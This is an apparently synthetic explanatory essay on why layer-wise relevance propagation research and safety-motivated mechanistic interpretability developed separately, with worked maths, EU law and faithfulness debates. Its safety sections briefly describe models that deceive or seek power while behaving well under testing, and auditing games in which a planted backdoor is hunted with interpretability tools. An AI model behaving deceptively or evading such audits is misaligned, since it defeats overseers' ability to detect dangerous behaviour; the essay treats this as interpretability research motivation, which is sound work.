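# Why relevance-propagation research stayed apart from safety-motivated interpretability

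## Two ways of explaining neural networks

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and mechanistic interpretability are two approaches to explaining what neural networks do. LRP traces a network's output back to the inputs and internal units that produced it. Researchers in Berlin published it in 2015, and it developed within explainable AI (XAI), the broad academic field of explaining AI decisions. The mechanistic interpretability community formed around a series of articles from 2020. It aims to reverse-engineer what networks compute, largely because many of its members worry about dangerous AI. Both groups look inside trained networks to find which parts are responsible for a given behaviour, but for years they made little use of each other's results.

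A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer below by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the total to produce its activation. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the outputs are good. Because programmers don't choose the weights themselves, they can't readily say why the network labeled one photograph a horse and another a cow.

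### Relevance propagation

LRP comes from three Berlin institutions: the Technical University (TU Berlin), the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) and the research institute BIFOLD. Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced the method in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions* (*PLOS ONE*, 2015). Fraunhofer HHI's retrospective, *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains*, names Klaus-Robert Müller and Wojciech Samek as leaders of the team. Müller heads the machine learning group at TU Berlin. Samek heads the AI department at HHI and is also a professor at TU Berlin. Both belong to BIFOLD, so it makes sense to treat the three institutions together as the Berlin groups.

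Bach and colleagues wanted to let a human expert check an image classifier. A classifier that detects cats, for example, computes a score for each picture, above zero for "cat" and below zero for "no cat". They wanted to know how much each pixel contributed to that score, and called this contribution the pixel's relevance. Relevance is positive for pixels that are evidence of a cat and negative for pixels that are evidence against one. The relevances can be drawn over the picture in colour as a heatmap. Samek, Arras and colleagues recall in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this kind of checking exposed a competition-winning model that recognised horse pictures by a copyright tag.

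The 2015 paper defines LRP through constraints that any solution has to meet, and leaves the exact formula open. The central constraint is conservation. The output neuron starts with a relevance equal to the score. The relevances one layer down must add up to the same number, and so must those in every layer below, down to the pixels. A propagation rule is a formula for dividing relevance at a given type of layer. The basic one divides a neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each input added to the neuron's total:

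Rᵢ = Σⱼ ( aᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ ) · Rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the activation of input i, wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to neuron j, and Rⱼ is the relevance of neuron j. The fraction is the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to input i. An input usually feeds many neurons, so the outer sum adds up the relevance it receives from each.

A single neuron with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −1 has contributions of 6 and −1. Its output is therefore 5, which is also the relevance to divide. The first input receives 6/5 of that relevance, or 6, and the second receives −1/5, or −1. The two relevances sum to 5, as conservation requires. The second is negative because that input lowered the output.

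Conservation alone does not guarantee the minus sign. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample in which each input's share is proportional to the absolute size of its contribution. In the case above, the inputs would get about 4.3 and 0.7, which still sum to 5, but the second input would now look like evidence in favour.

A second layer shows the propagation at work. Call the neuron above A, and add a neuron B that has the same two inputs with weights 1 and 1, so that its activation is 3. An output neuron takes A with weight 2 and B with weight −1 and arrives at 10 − 3 = 7. By the basic rule A has relevance 10 and B has −3. One layer further down, the shares come out like this:

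| | share from A | share from B | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| first input (2) | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| second input (1) | −2 | −1 | −3 |
| sum | 10 | −3 | 7 |

A quicker way to get the last column is to multiply each input by the gradient of the score with respect to it, which is the rate at which the score changes when that input changes slightly. For the first input, the gradient is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and multiplying it by the input 2 gives 10. For the second, the gradient is −3, and multiplying it by the input 1 gives −3. Bach and colleagues had presented LRP as different from derivative-based methods, since its formulas make sense even for functions without derivatives. But Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, proved that for networks with ReLUs the basic rule always equals gradient times input. Along any path through the network, the activation of each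 intermediate neuron appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the input multiplied by the weights along the path, and summing over the paths gives gradient times input. The result holds with ReLUs because an active one has slope 1 and an inactive one blocks both gradient and relevance. For other activation functions, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves more generally that the rule is still a chain of gradients, except that the ratio of each function's output to its input replaces its slope.

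Most neurons also have a bias, a constant added to the total, and the equivalence holds only if the denominator includes it. The bias then absorbs some of the relevance. If the single neuron from the first example had a bias of 5, it would output 10. Its inputs would still receive 6 and −1, and the other 5 would stay with the bias. Relevance is therefore exactly conserved down to the inputs only in a network without biases. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) suggests setting all biases to zero to check whether an LRP program is correct.

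The other qualification is that LRP is a family of rules, and the equality with gradient times input covers the simplest one. That basic rule becomes unstable when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. For example, contributions of 6 and −5.9 produce shares of 60 and −59. Bach and colleagues therefore offered one version that adds a small stabilising constant to the denominator, and another that handles positive and negative contributions separately and weights them as the user chooses. Arras and colleagues report that the stabilised rule works well for text, while other rules suit image networks better. The equality does not carry over to the rules that Berlin researchers often preferred for images, or to those they later wrote for transformers, the architecture of today's language models.

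### Circuits, patching and sparse autoencoders

In March 2020, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues opened the Circuits series in the online journal *Distill* with *Zoom In*. They worked at OpenAI and had spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of one image classifier, InceptionV1. They proposed that single neurons, and even single weights, were worth serious study. They used "feature" to mean something in the input that a neuron or a combination of neurons responds to, such as a curve or a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features together with the weights that connect them.

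Olah and colleagues' simplest example is a neuron in the later layers of InceptionV1 that detects cars. It combines earlier features, with wheels at the bottom of its field of view and windows at the top. The car, wheel and window features and the weights between them form a circuit. Anyone who understands this circuit can predict, for instance, that a picture with the wheels above the windows should excite the car neuron less. Olah and colleagues emphasize such predictions, arguing that if you understand a circuit, you should be able to say in advance what will change when you edit its weights.

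The research moved to language models in 2021, after several of the researchers had left OpenAI for Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compared their task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They hoped that this would help explain current safety problems and perhaps anticipate those of powerful models not yet built. They began with transformers of at most two layers that contained only attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. Even in these small models they found a circuit in which some heads, which they named induction heads, look for an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. After the text A B A B A, for example, they predict B. The name mechanistic interpretability, which Chris Olah had coined during the *Distill* series,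 spread with this work.

In a bigger model, researchers first have to find out which components matter for a task, and activation patching is the standard tool. It replaces one internal activation with the value it has on another input and measures how the output changes. The two-layer network from the LRP example, with a ReLU on the output neuron, illustrates this. On the inputs 2 and 1, A has activation 5, B has 3, and the output is 7. On the inputs 1 and 2, A has activation 1. Replacing A's 5 with that 1 while running the first inputs again changes the output neuron's total to 2 − 3 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. The output falls from 7 to 0, so the measured effect of A is 7.

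With language models, the two inputs are usually sentences that differ in one respect. For example, "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to" should continue with "Anna", but if Anna gives the book, it should continue with "Ben". If transplanting a component's activation from one run into the other shifts the model's answer from one name to the other, that component must carry information about who gave and who received.

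Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, which takes a lot of compute in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. According to *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025), each estimate is the difference between the component's two activations multiplied by the gradient of the output measure, and computing all the estimates takes two forward runs and one backward run. In the toy network, the difference for A is 1 − 5 = −4 and the gradient is 2, so the estimate is −8. The true effect was −7. The estimate is off because it assumes the slope at the original input stays the same as A goes from 5 to 1, but the ReLU changes the slope partway.

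This is close to what LRP does. If the replacement value for A is zero, attribution patching gives −5 × 2 = −10, and A's relevance under the basic rule was 10. On a plain ReLU network, the two calculations are the same up to the sign. So a lack of shared mathematics does not explain why the communities stayed apart.

The remaining tool addresses a problem Olah and colleagues found early. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections. They suspected that networks save space this way. InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs, which works as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. They called this superposition.

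Suppose that two neurons have to represent three features. Cat faces produce the activations (1, 0), dog heads (0, 1) and cars (0.7, 0.7). A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that rewrites the two activations as a longer list, here of three numbers, and then rebuilds the original two from the list. It is trained to rebuild them accurately and is penalised for lists with many non-zero entries. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could mean 0.7 of a cat plus 0.7 of a dog, or one car. The second reading needs one non-zero entry instead of two, so it is penalised less, and the autoencoder learns a separate entry for cars, which neither neuron represents on its own. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), a history of the term and the community that uses it, reports that Anthropic's 2023 results with this method set off a flurry of follow-up work.

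### What staying apart can mean

Two research communities can stay apart in at least four ways. Researchers on one side may not cite papers from the other. The two sides may publish and meet in different places. People may not move between them as students, employees or co-authors. Or researchers may not use the other side's methods. These are easy to confuse, but missing citations, for example, do not show that nobody used the methods.

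Research communities can share methods without sharing citations. *Zoom In* does not cite the 2015 LRP paper, but it does cite a 2017 paper on PatternLRP, a related method, with Müller among its authors. Some Berlin work had evidently reached the Circuits researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe an even clearer case in a neighbouring split, between mechanistic interpretability and the academics who had studied language models for years. The two groups often used much the same methods but had different venues, social circles and citations. For example, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in mechanistic interpretability, traced activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two academic papers had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

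Separation can also be one-sided, and it can change over time. Arras and colleagues, writing from Berlin in 2025, discuss induction heads and automated circuit discovery as a matter of course. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), also from Berlin, calls attribution methods central to mechanistic interpretability and cites work on attribution patching. These citations do not show that safety researchers were citing Berlin's work in return. By 2025, though, at least one project combined people and methods from both sides. *RelP* has Nanda as a co-author alongside researchers from TU Berlin and BIFOLD, and it uses LRP inside a patching procedure. The separation that needs explaining therefore runs mainly from 2020 to about 2025.

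### A test for explanations

Any two research communities differ in dozens of ways, and most of the differences have nothing to do with whether they read each other. A difference deserves to count as an explanation of the separation if it meets four conditions:

- The difference existed. It has to show in what people wrote, did or spent money on at the time, since each side's later picture of the other may be a caricature.
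- It came before the separation. Groups that ignore each other drift apart, so a difference that opened up afterwards may be a result.
- It supplies a way of causing the separation. There has to be some plausible route from the difference to a researcher not citing a paper, not attending a meeting, not hiring a person or not trying a method.
- It fails to appear where contact was good. If researchers who differed in just this respect worked together happily, the difference cannot have been enough to keep others apart.

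The safety researchers' turn to language models may have made the separation worse, but it came too late to have started it. After 2021 there was some difference in subject matter, with the Berlin groups explaining image classifiers and the safety researchers studying language models. But the missing citation in *Zoom In* dates from 2020, when Olah and colleagues were also studying an image classifier. It was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, as was one of the networks that Bach and colleagues had explained five years earlier. The Berlin groups also applied LRP to text early on. *What is relevant in a text document?* used it to find the words for and against a text classifier's decision.

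The four meanings of separation matter most for the condition about causes. Attending different conferences would explain quite well why people did not meet. It would explain less well why they did not use a method, because *PLOS ONE* is free to read online and anyone looking for ways to assign credit inside a network could have found the paper there. Since an explanation can succeed for one kind of separation and fail for another, it would be a mistake to call it simply right or wrong.

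The condition about good contact is the hardest to apply because there are few cases to compare. *RelP* appeared ten years after LRP, and its authors may have been unusual in many ways. Their collaboration can show that a difference present in it was not an absolute barrier, but not how much that difference discouraged other collaborations.

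## Different aims: explaining decisions and reverse-engineering models

Perhaps the two groups stayed apart because they were asking different questions. The argument runs like this:

- The Berlin groups wanted to explain single decisions to users, experts and regulators.
- Safety researchers wanted to know what a model has learned and whether it is dangerous.
- People with different questions have no need to read each other.
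- So the two groups had little reason to read each other, and mostly didn't.

This is partly true. But the Berlin groups wanted to explain more than single decisions. And two fields that ask different questions are justified in ignoring each other only if one field's answers don't help the other.

### What the Berlin groups wanted

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek, Wiegand and Müller, 2017) gave four reasons for wanting explanations. It appeared in a journal of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that sets technical standards for telecommunications, so its readers probably included engineers and officials as well as AI researchers.

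One reason was to verify that a system works as it should. The article's example is a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia. It rated asthmatic patients with heart problems as low-risk because such patients in the training data had been under close medical supervision and had often survived. A doctor who saw what the model relied on would notice the mistake at once. The other reasons were to improve systems by finding their weaknesses, to learn about the world from them, and to comply with the law. As an example of the legal reason, the article mentions people who may want to know why a bank's AI turned them down for a loan. Only this last reason is mainly about explaining a decision to the person it affects.

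The Berlin groups' methods were narrower than their aims. Samek and colleagues presented two methods, LRP and a gradient-based one called sensitivity analysis, and both explain a model's decision about one photograph, document or video at a time. Someone who looked only at the methods could easily have concluded that the groups cared only about single decisions.

Two years later, Samek and Müller (2019) discussed who needs which explanation in *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. For an ordinary user, a smoothed heatmap that roughly marks the important region may be enough. A developer needs the full resolution and the evidence against the decision. In medicine, a system might tell the patient that a blood sugar value is too high and tell the doctor about an unusual relation between several blood values. A hospital or a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration might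 have little interest in individual patients and want to know instead what patterns the system has learned from all of them. So it was a mistake to list regulators with users in the argument, because by the Berlin groups' own account, at least some regulators want to know about the model.

The groups' history of their own work also supports this. In 2025, Fraunhofer HHI divided this work into three phases. From 2012 to 2018 the aim was to explain individual predictions. From 2018 to 2023 it was to understand what happens inside the model, for example with concept relevance propagation, which follows relevance through neurons that respond to particular concepts. Since 2023 it has been to understand models systematically, down to every neuron, which is the purpose of the SemanticLens tool. Samek compares the task to checking an Airbus, whose engineers have to know the function and reliability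 of each of more than four million parts. The stated goal is AI systems that people can audit.

The Berlin groups turned to studying the inside of the model two years before the Circuits articles. This is a problem for the argument from different aims, because it means the aims were converging just as the separation began.

A history written in 2025 needs some caution, though, because mechanistic interpretability was famous by then and it would have been natural to present earlier Berlin work as leading up to it. In an interview, Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Explainable AI*, Samek went further and said that methods from the middle phase form the basis of mechanistic interpretability. That seems half right. One of his examples is activation maximisation, which generates the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, and Olah had long worked with the same idea under the name feature visualisation.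 His other example, concept relevance propagation, came after the first Circuits articles and so can't have been a basis for them.

The earlier documents still support the main point. In 2019 Samek and Müller already listed explaining a network's neurons and its overall behaviour alongside explaining single predictions. They also named certifying models as a possible use of explanations, but left the details to future work. In the later interview Samek described a concrete check that would automatically test whether a skin cancer model follows the ABCDE rule, the checklist doctors use to judge a mole.

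### What European law demands

Explaining single decisions to outsiders matters most in law. Fraunhofer HHI cites both the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its AI Act as signs of the field's success, though neither law mentions heatmaps.

Under the GDPR, people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what this means in a case brought by an Austrian woman. A mobile operator had refused her a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), the Court held that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. Providing the algorithm or describing every step of the computation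 would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to explain how far different data would have changed the result.

The AI Act adds two duties for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring and in credit scoring. They fall on different parties:

- **Article 13** binds the provider, roughly the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The system must be transparent enough for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must include whatever information the deployer needs for this.
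- **Article 86** binds the deployer. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already grant the right, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*.

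Article 13 does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment set it to start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the lateness of technical standards for high-risk systems as one reason for the delay. Only one standard had appeared by then, and it concerns quality management.

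It is less clear when Article 86 will apply in practice. *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the amendment, does not list it among the postponed parts, so it applies from the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk have been postponed, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

A heatmap could be part of what a provider supplies under Article 13, but on its own it would probably not be enough for either article. Suppose the two-layer network from the previous section scores loan applications from savings and debts, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with savings of 2 and debts of 1 scores 7 and gets no loan. Under the basic LRP rule, savings have a relevance of 10 and debts of −3. These values correctly show her that her debts counted against her, but not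 that savings of 2.6 would have been enough. Since savings already appear strongly in her favour, she might not think of saving more. An expert could recover the gradient from the relevance and calculate the savings she needed, but in general only under the basic rule and while the same ReLUs stay active.

Günther and colleagues describe a worse case with SHAP, a widely used attribution method that also divides a model's output among its inputs. A doctor using a model that predicts heart disease looks at a plot of the SHAP values for age among similar patients. The values rise with age, so it seems that an older patient would have a higher predicted risk. But for the doctor's own patient, the prediction falls when only age goes up. The SHAP values of the other inputs can also change with age, and the plot for age does not show that. Günther and colleagues propose that providers add a card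 to each explanation, stating in plain language which conclusions it supports and for what range of inputs. They develop cards for SHAP and for counterfactual explanations (statements of what would have changed the outcome), but a heatmap from LRP would need something similar.

Other papers reach different conclusions about how well attribution methods fit the Act. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) scores a range of methods against the Act's provisions and puts SHAP near the top for Article 86. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when two inputs are correlated, retraining the model can change which of them ranks as the most important, and that a provider who relies on such a ranking fails the transparency requirement in Article 13. The paper presents this as its own interpretation of the law. The two conclusions are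 compatible, since the best available method may still not be good enough.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) argues that explanations from current XAI methods do not by themselves give people what they need to contest a decision under the GDPR. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces the same worry to a 2017 paper by Edwards and Veale, which held that even an accurate attribution is not a meaningful explanation if the person can't use it to contest or correct anything. Article 86 of the EU AI Act also requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure, for example whether an employee made the final decision, and a heatmap doesn't contain that information.

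There was demand for explanations of single decisions, and the GDPR, which dates from 2016, could have shaped the Berlin groups' work before the separation. It can't have been their original motive, because the 2015 paper on LRP is older. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, came too late to have started the separation.

The Act also goes beyond single decisions. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, the philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) point to Article 14, which requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its capacities and limits and notice when it behaves abnormally. They argue that this takes general knowledge of how the trained system works. Safety researchers were looking for very similar knowledge.

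### What safety researchers wanted

The best evidence for their aims before the separation is *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a 2019 post. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. The post is based on long exchanges with Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, but its author warns that it is an interpretation of his views and may get them wrong.

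It lists four ways interpretability could make AGI safer, in Olah's order of importance. The first is auditing, in which developers would inspect a model with every tool they have before releasing it. If the model had learned something dangerous, they would discard it and try again. The others are designing models deliberately instead of by trial and error, giving a model feedback on how it reached an answer as well as on the answer, and using models as "microscopes" for studying the world.

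Olah's team measured its progress on auditing with a game. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it classifies any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher then has to identify the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the images the network gets wrong. The goal is to have tools that find problems reliably rather than by luck.

The post also comes close to stating the difference in aims. Olah believed that with enough effort people could turn an entire neural network into code they could read, even if the code were as long as that of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The author contrasts this with a lot of other interpretability work, which tries to approximate what networks do in particular cases. The post does not name LRP, and the description fits it only loosely, since LRP works from the network's own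 weights. The description better fits LIME, another popular method, which explains a prediction by building a simple model that imitates the network on similar inputs. But a reader who knew the XAI field only in outline might well have grouped the two methods together.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the case again in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), with more emphasis on deception. Training could give a model a tendency to deceive people or seek power, and behavioural tests might miss it because a deceptive model could behave well during them. Amodei compares this to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He hopes for something like an MRI scan for AI, which would show a model's tendencies to lie or seek power, its vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards) and much else. Anthropic had already tried a version of Olah's game,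 in which a "red team" planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" found it, some with the help of interpretability tools.

Amodei's worry about deceptive models is the best support for the argument that the two fields had different aims. LRP starts from an output that the model has already produced, while a deceptive model is dangerous because of outputs it has not produced yet. But Amodei was writing in 2025. The 2019 post presents auditing as a remedy for more ordinary failures, and says that it could help a lot as long as the model isn't actively trying to fool the tools. So the use of interpretability that Olah considered most important in 2019 did not depend on deception, the danger that would most separate it from the Berlin groups' work.

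### Where the aims overlap

Auditing as Olah described it is hard to distinguish from verification as Samek and colleagues described it. In both cases, a trained model performs well, and the question is whether it has learned the right thing. According to *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, Olah worried that a model might have learned a "dangerous proxy" for what its developers wanted. The copyright tag in the horse pictures is a proxy, and so is asthma in the pneumonia model, which could have killed people without any intention to deceive.

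Both sides also wanted to learn from models, which gave them the same technical task of extracting a network's knowledge. The 2017 article by Samek and colleagues mentions that AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move that no expert expected and that turned out to decide the game. The article suggests that if people could extract what such systems know, they might find new strategies or, in the sciences, new laws of nature. For the Berlin groups, this was a way to do science. Olah's microscope had a different purpose. Instead of building an AI agent that acts in the world, people would train a model only to make predictions, study what it had learned and then act on that knowledge themselves. Olah saw this as a way to avoid building dangerous agents, although probably not a competitive one.

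People outside Berlin shared even the legal motive. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei notes that the law keeps opaque models out of some applications, such as mortgage assessments, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions. Anthropic hoped for a commercial advantage in industries that value such explanations.

The motives behind these aims did differ, as did how much seemed to be at stake. The Berlin groups mostly had in mind medical systems, scientific models and classifiers that rely on spurious cues. Olah and Amodei were thinking about systems that might one day be more capable than the people overseeing them. This difference could easily affect which conferences people attend or whom they hire, but it is a poor reason for not using a method, because a tool that shows what a model relies on works the same way regardless of why someone uses it.

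### One prediction or the whole model

Much of the apparent difference in aim is really a difference in unit. The aim is what somebody wants an explanation for, such as contesting a refusal or catching a dangerous model. The unit is how much the explanation covers. XAI researchers call an explanation local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers the model as a whole. People often speak as if LRP were local and mechanistic interpretability global, but both groups have worked at both levels:

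| | one prediction | the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Berlin groups | a heatmap for a doctor who is checking a diagnosis | sorting many heatmaps into groups to find a classifier's usual strategies |
| safety researchers | tracing how a model answers one question | checking a model for deception before release |

The traced question in the table is an example from Amodei. When a language model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the word "capital" leads to "Austin". This explains a single answer, as a heatmap does, but in far more detail. Basic activation patching is also local, since it compares the model's behaviour on one pair of inputs.

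Kästner and Crook nevertheless see a difference of principle. In their view, XAI has followed a "divide-and-conquer strategy", providing each user with a suitable explanation in each context, and no collection of such explanations will add up to an understanding of how the system works. They don't think global methods solve this either. A partial dependence plot, for example, is global because it shows how a model's output varies on average with one input, but it doesn't explain what happens inside the model. They want what they call a holistic explanation, which would show how all the working parts of a model produce its behaviour.

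Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Highlighting the label as the relevant part of the image does not explain why the label outweighs the fruit. Researchers found the explanation in neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Knowing this, one can predict that other labels will also cause misclassifications.

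This shows that a heatmap is not enough on its own, but one that highlighted the label would still have been a good first clue. Samek and Müller stress that in an extreme case one image is enough to expose a misbehaving classifier, while conventional evaluation needs a large set of test images. In such a case, a local explanation helps audit the model.

The harder problem for a local method is finding the right image. In Olah's auditing game, a heatmap for a picture of a dog and a cat would reveal the modification at once, because both animals would appear as evidence for a rifle. But the auditor has no reason to try that picture. A classifier with a thousand categories has almost half a million possible pairs, and the modification could involve any of them. Someone who can read the weights might find the odd connection to "rifle" without guessing. So for audits of this kind, the safety researchers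 had good reason to want more than heatmaps.

Safety-motivated researchers did not have good reason to ignore LRP, since it assigns relevance to the neurons in every layer as it works back from the output to the pixels. An auditor with a suspicion about the "rifle" output could use it to find the neurons that contribute to that output. The published heatmaps made it easy to assume that LRP assigns relevance only to the input, and a difference in aims could have kept people from reading far enough to correct that mistake. This plausibly explains missing citations, but it is a much weaker explanation of why people who wanted to audit models did not try the method.

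## The dispute over whether heatmaps are faithful

Safety researchers would have had a better reason to leave LRP alone if heatmaps simply didn't work. The argument goes like this:

- From 2017 on, researchers showed that popular heatmap methods were not faithful, meaning that the heatmaps did not reflect what the model actually computes.
- The people who started mechanistic interpretability knew this.
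- So they had good reason to build something else.

The dispute over faithfulness can explain the separation only if the criticisms are correct and apply to LRP, not just to other methods that produce similar heatmaps.

### Where the name came from

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish his work on circuits from saliency maps, the heatmaps that dominated interpretability at the time. In two 2024 posts, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he recalls that many of his colleagues at Google Brain were "deeply skeptical" of saliency maps. Shortly before he left, a senior colleague told him that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted skeptics like these to see that his work was different and to give it a second look.

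Olah was remembering events from about six years earlier, and in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* he told the story of the colleague without mentioning saliency maps. But documents from the time support his account. Several of the critical papers came from Google Brain, and one from 2017, which criticised LRP by name, included thanks to Olah for "valuable discussions".

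Olah's posts are about other people's distrust, though, and do not mention LRP or say that he had tested it. The name was partly meant to get a hearing from people who had given up on heatmaps, so it made sense to keep a distance from all heatmap methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe count the 2015 LRP paper among the gradient-based saliency methods, so LRP could easily have shared the reputation of the rest.

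### Two early tests that included LRP

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), the paper that thanked Olah, tried LRP and other methods on a linear model with two inputs, which is about the simplest network there is. The paper came from researchers at Google Brain and TU Berlin, including Müller.

In Kindermans and colleagues' example, the first input contains a signal that the model has to recover, plus a disturbance they call a distractor. The second input contains only the distractor. The model can recover the signal by subtracting the second input from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. If the signal is 0.5 and the distractor is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and the output is 0.5. LRP's basic rule then gives the inputs relevances of 2.5 and −2. Kindermans and colleagues think the first input should get 0.5 instead, and the second should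 get nothing because it contains no signal.

Whether the objection is right depends on what the explanation is for. The −2 would mislead a neuroscientist who wanted to know which part of a brain scan carries the signal, but not someone who wanted to know what the model computes, since the model does subtract 2. Activation patching would give the same answer, because replacing the second input with zero raises the output by 2. So this is a good objection to using LRP to find the signal in the data, but not to LRP's faithfulness to the model.

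Their remedy, PatternAttribution, estimates from data which part of each neuron's input is signal and assigns relevance on that basis. They present it as an improvement within the LRP framework. The PatternLRP paper that *Zoom In* cites appears to be an early version of the PatternAttribution paper, so the Circuits researchers probably knew both the criticism and the remedy.

Later that year Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, tested whether heatmaps react to a change that doesn't affect the model's output. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and made a second network for the shifted images, with the same weights but with first-layer biases adjusted to compensate. The two networks always give the same output, so one would expect the same heatmaps. Plain gradients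 passed this test, but LRP and gradient times input failed.

The single neuron with weights 3 and −1 shows why. On the inputs 2 and 1, it outputs 5, and the relevances are 6 and −1. If both inputs are reduced by 1 and a bias of 2 is added to compensate, the output is still 5, but the relevances become 3 and 0, and the remaining 2 stays with the bias. Kindermans and colleagues chose a shift that made a pattern of checkered boxes appear in the heatmap of a digit.

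This criticism does apply to LRP. Relevance under the basic rule measures a contribution relative to zero, and zero means black in one version of the digits and white in the other. But any method that measures the difference an input makes needs a reference point. In activation patching, too, the measured effect depends on the replacement value. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many failures of attribution methods to choices that researchers leave unstated, including the choice of reference point, and that seems to describe this case. PatternAttribution passed the test because it computes its reference point from the data.

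### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported the test that most damaged the reputation of heatmaps. The researchers, most of them at Google Brain, took a trained image classifier, Inception v3, and replaced its weights with random numbers in 17 steps, starting at the output and working back toward the input. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. If a heatmap reflects what the network has learned, it should change a lot.

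They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. Such a network can only memorise its training images and does no better than guessing on new ones. Its heatmaps should therefore look different from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

Guided backpropagation did worst. It computes the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass. Its heatmaps hardly changed however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the activations of the last convolutional layer.

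Adebayo and colleagues did not run LRP, but they did test gradient times input, which is closely equivalent to LRP's basic rule. The outline of a bird remained visible after they had randomised several blocks of the network, because multiplying by the image copies its shapes into the heatmap. But when they took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the rank correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. So the basic rule does depend on what the network has learned, although this isn't visible from the outline alone.

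The 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues showed that guided backpropagation was unreliable and that plausible pictures prove little, but it did not show much about LRP. They hoped it would be a step towards better evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods", but to some extent it was treated as a verdict anyway. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) describes saliency maps as a single method whose outputs barely change when layers have random values. This is untrue of plain gradients, one of the oldest ways of making such maps.

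Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned the test itself, finding that its results depend on the task. They built images containing more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained models to recognise only one of them. On these images, guided backpropagation passed the test as well as the plain gradient did, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

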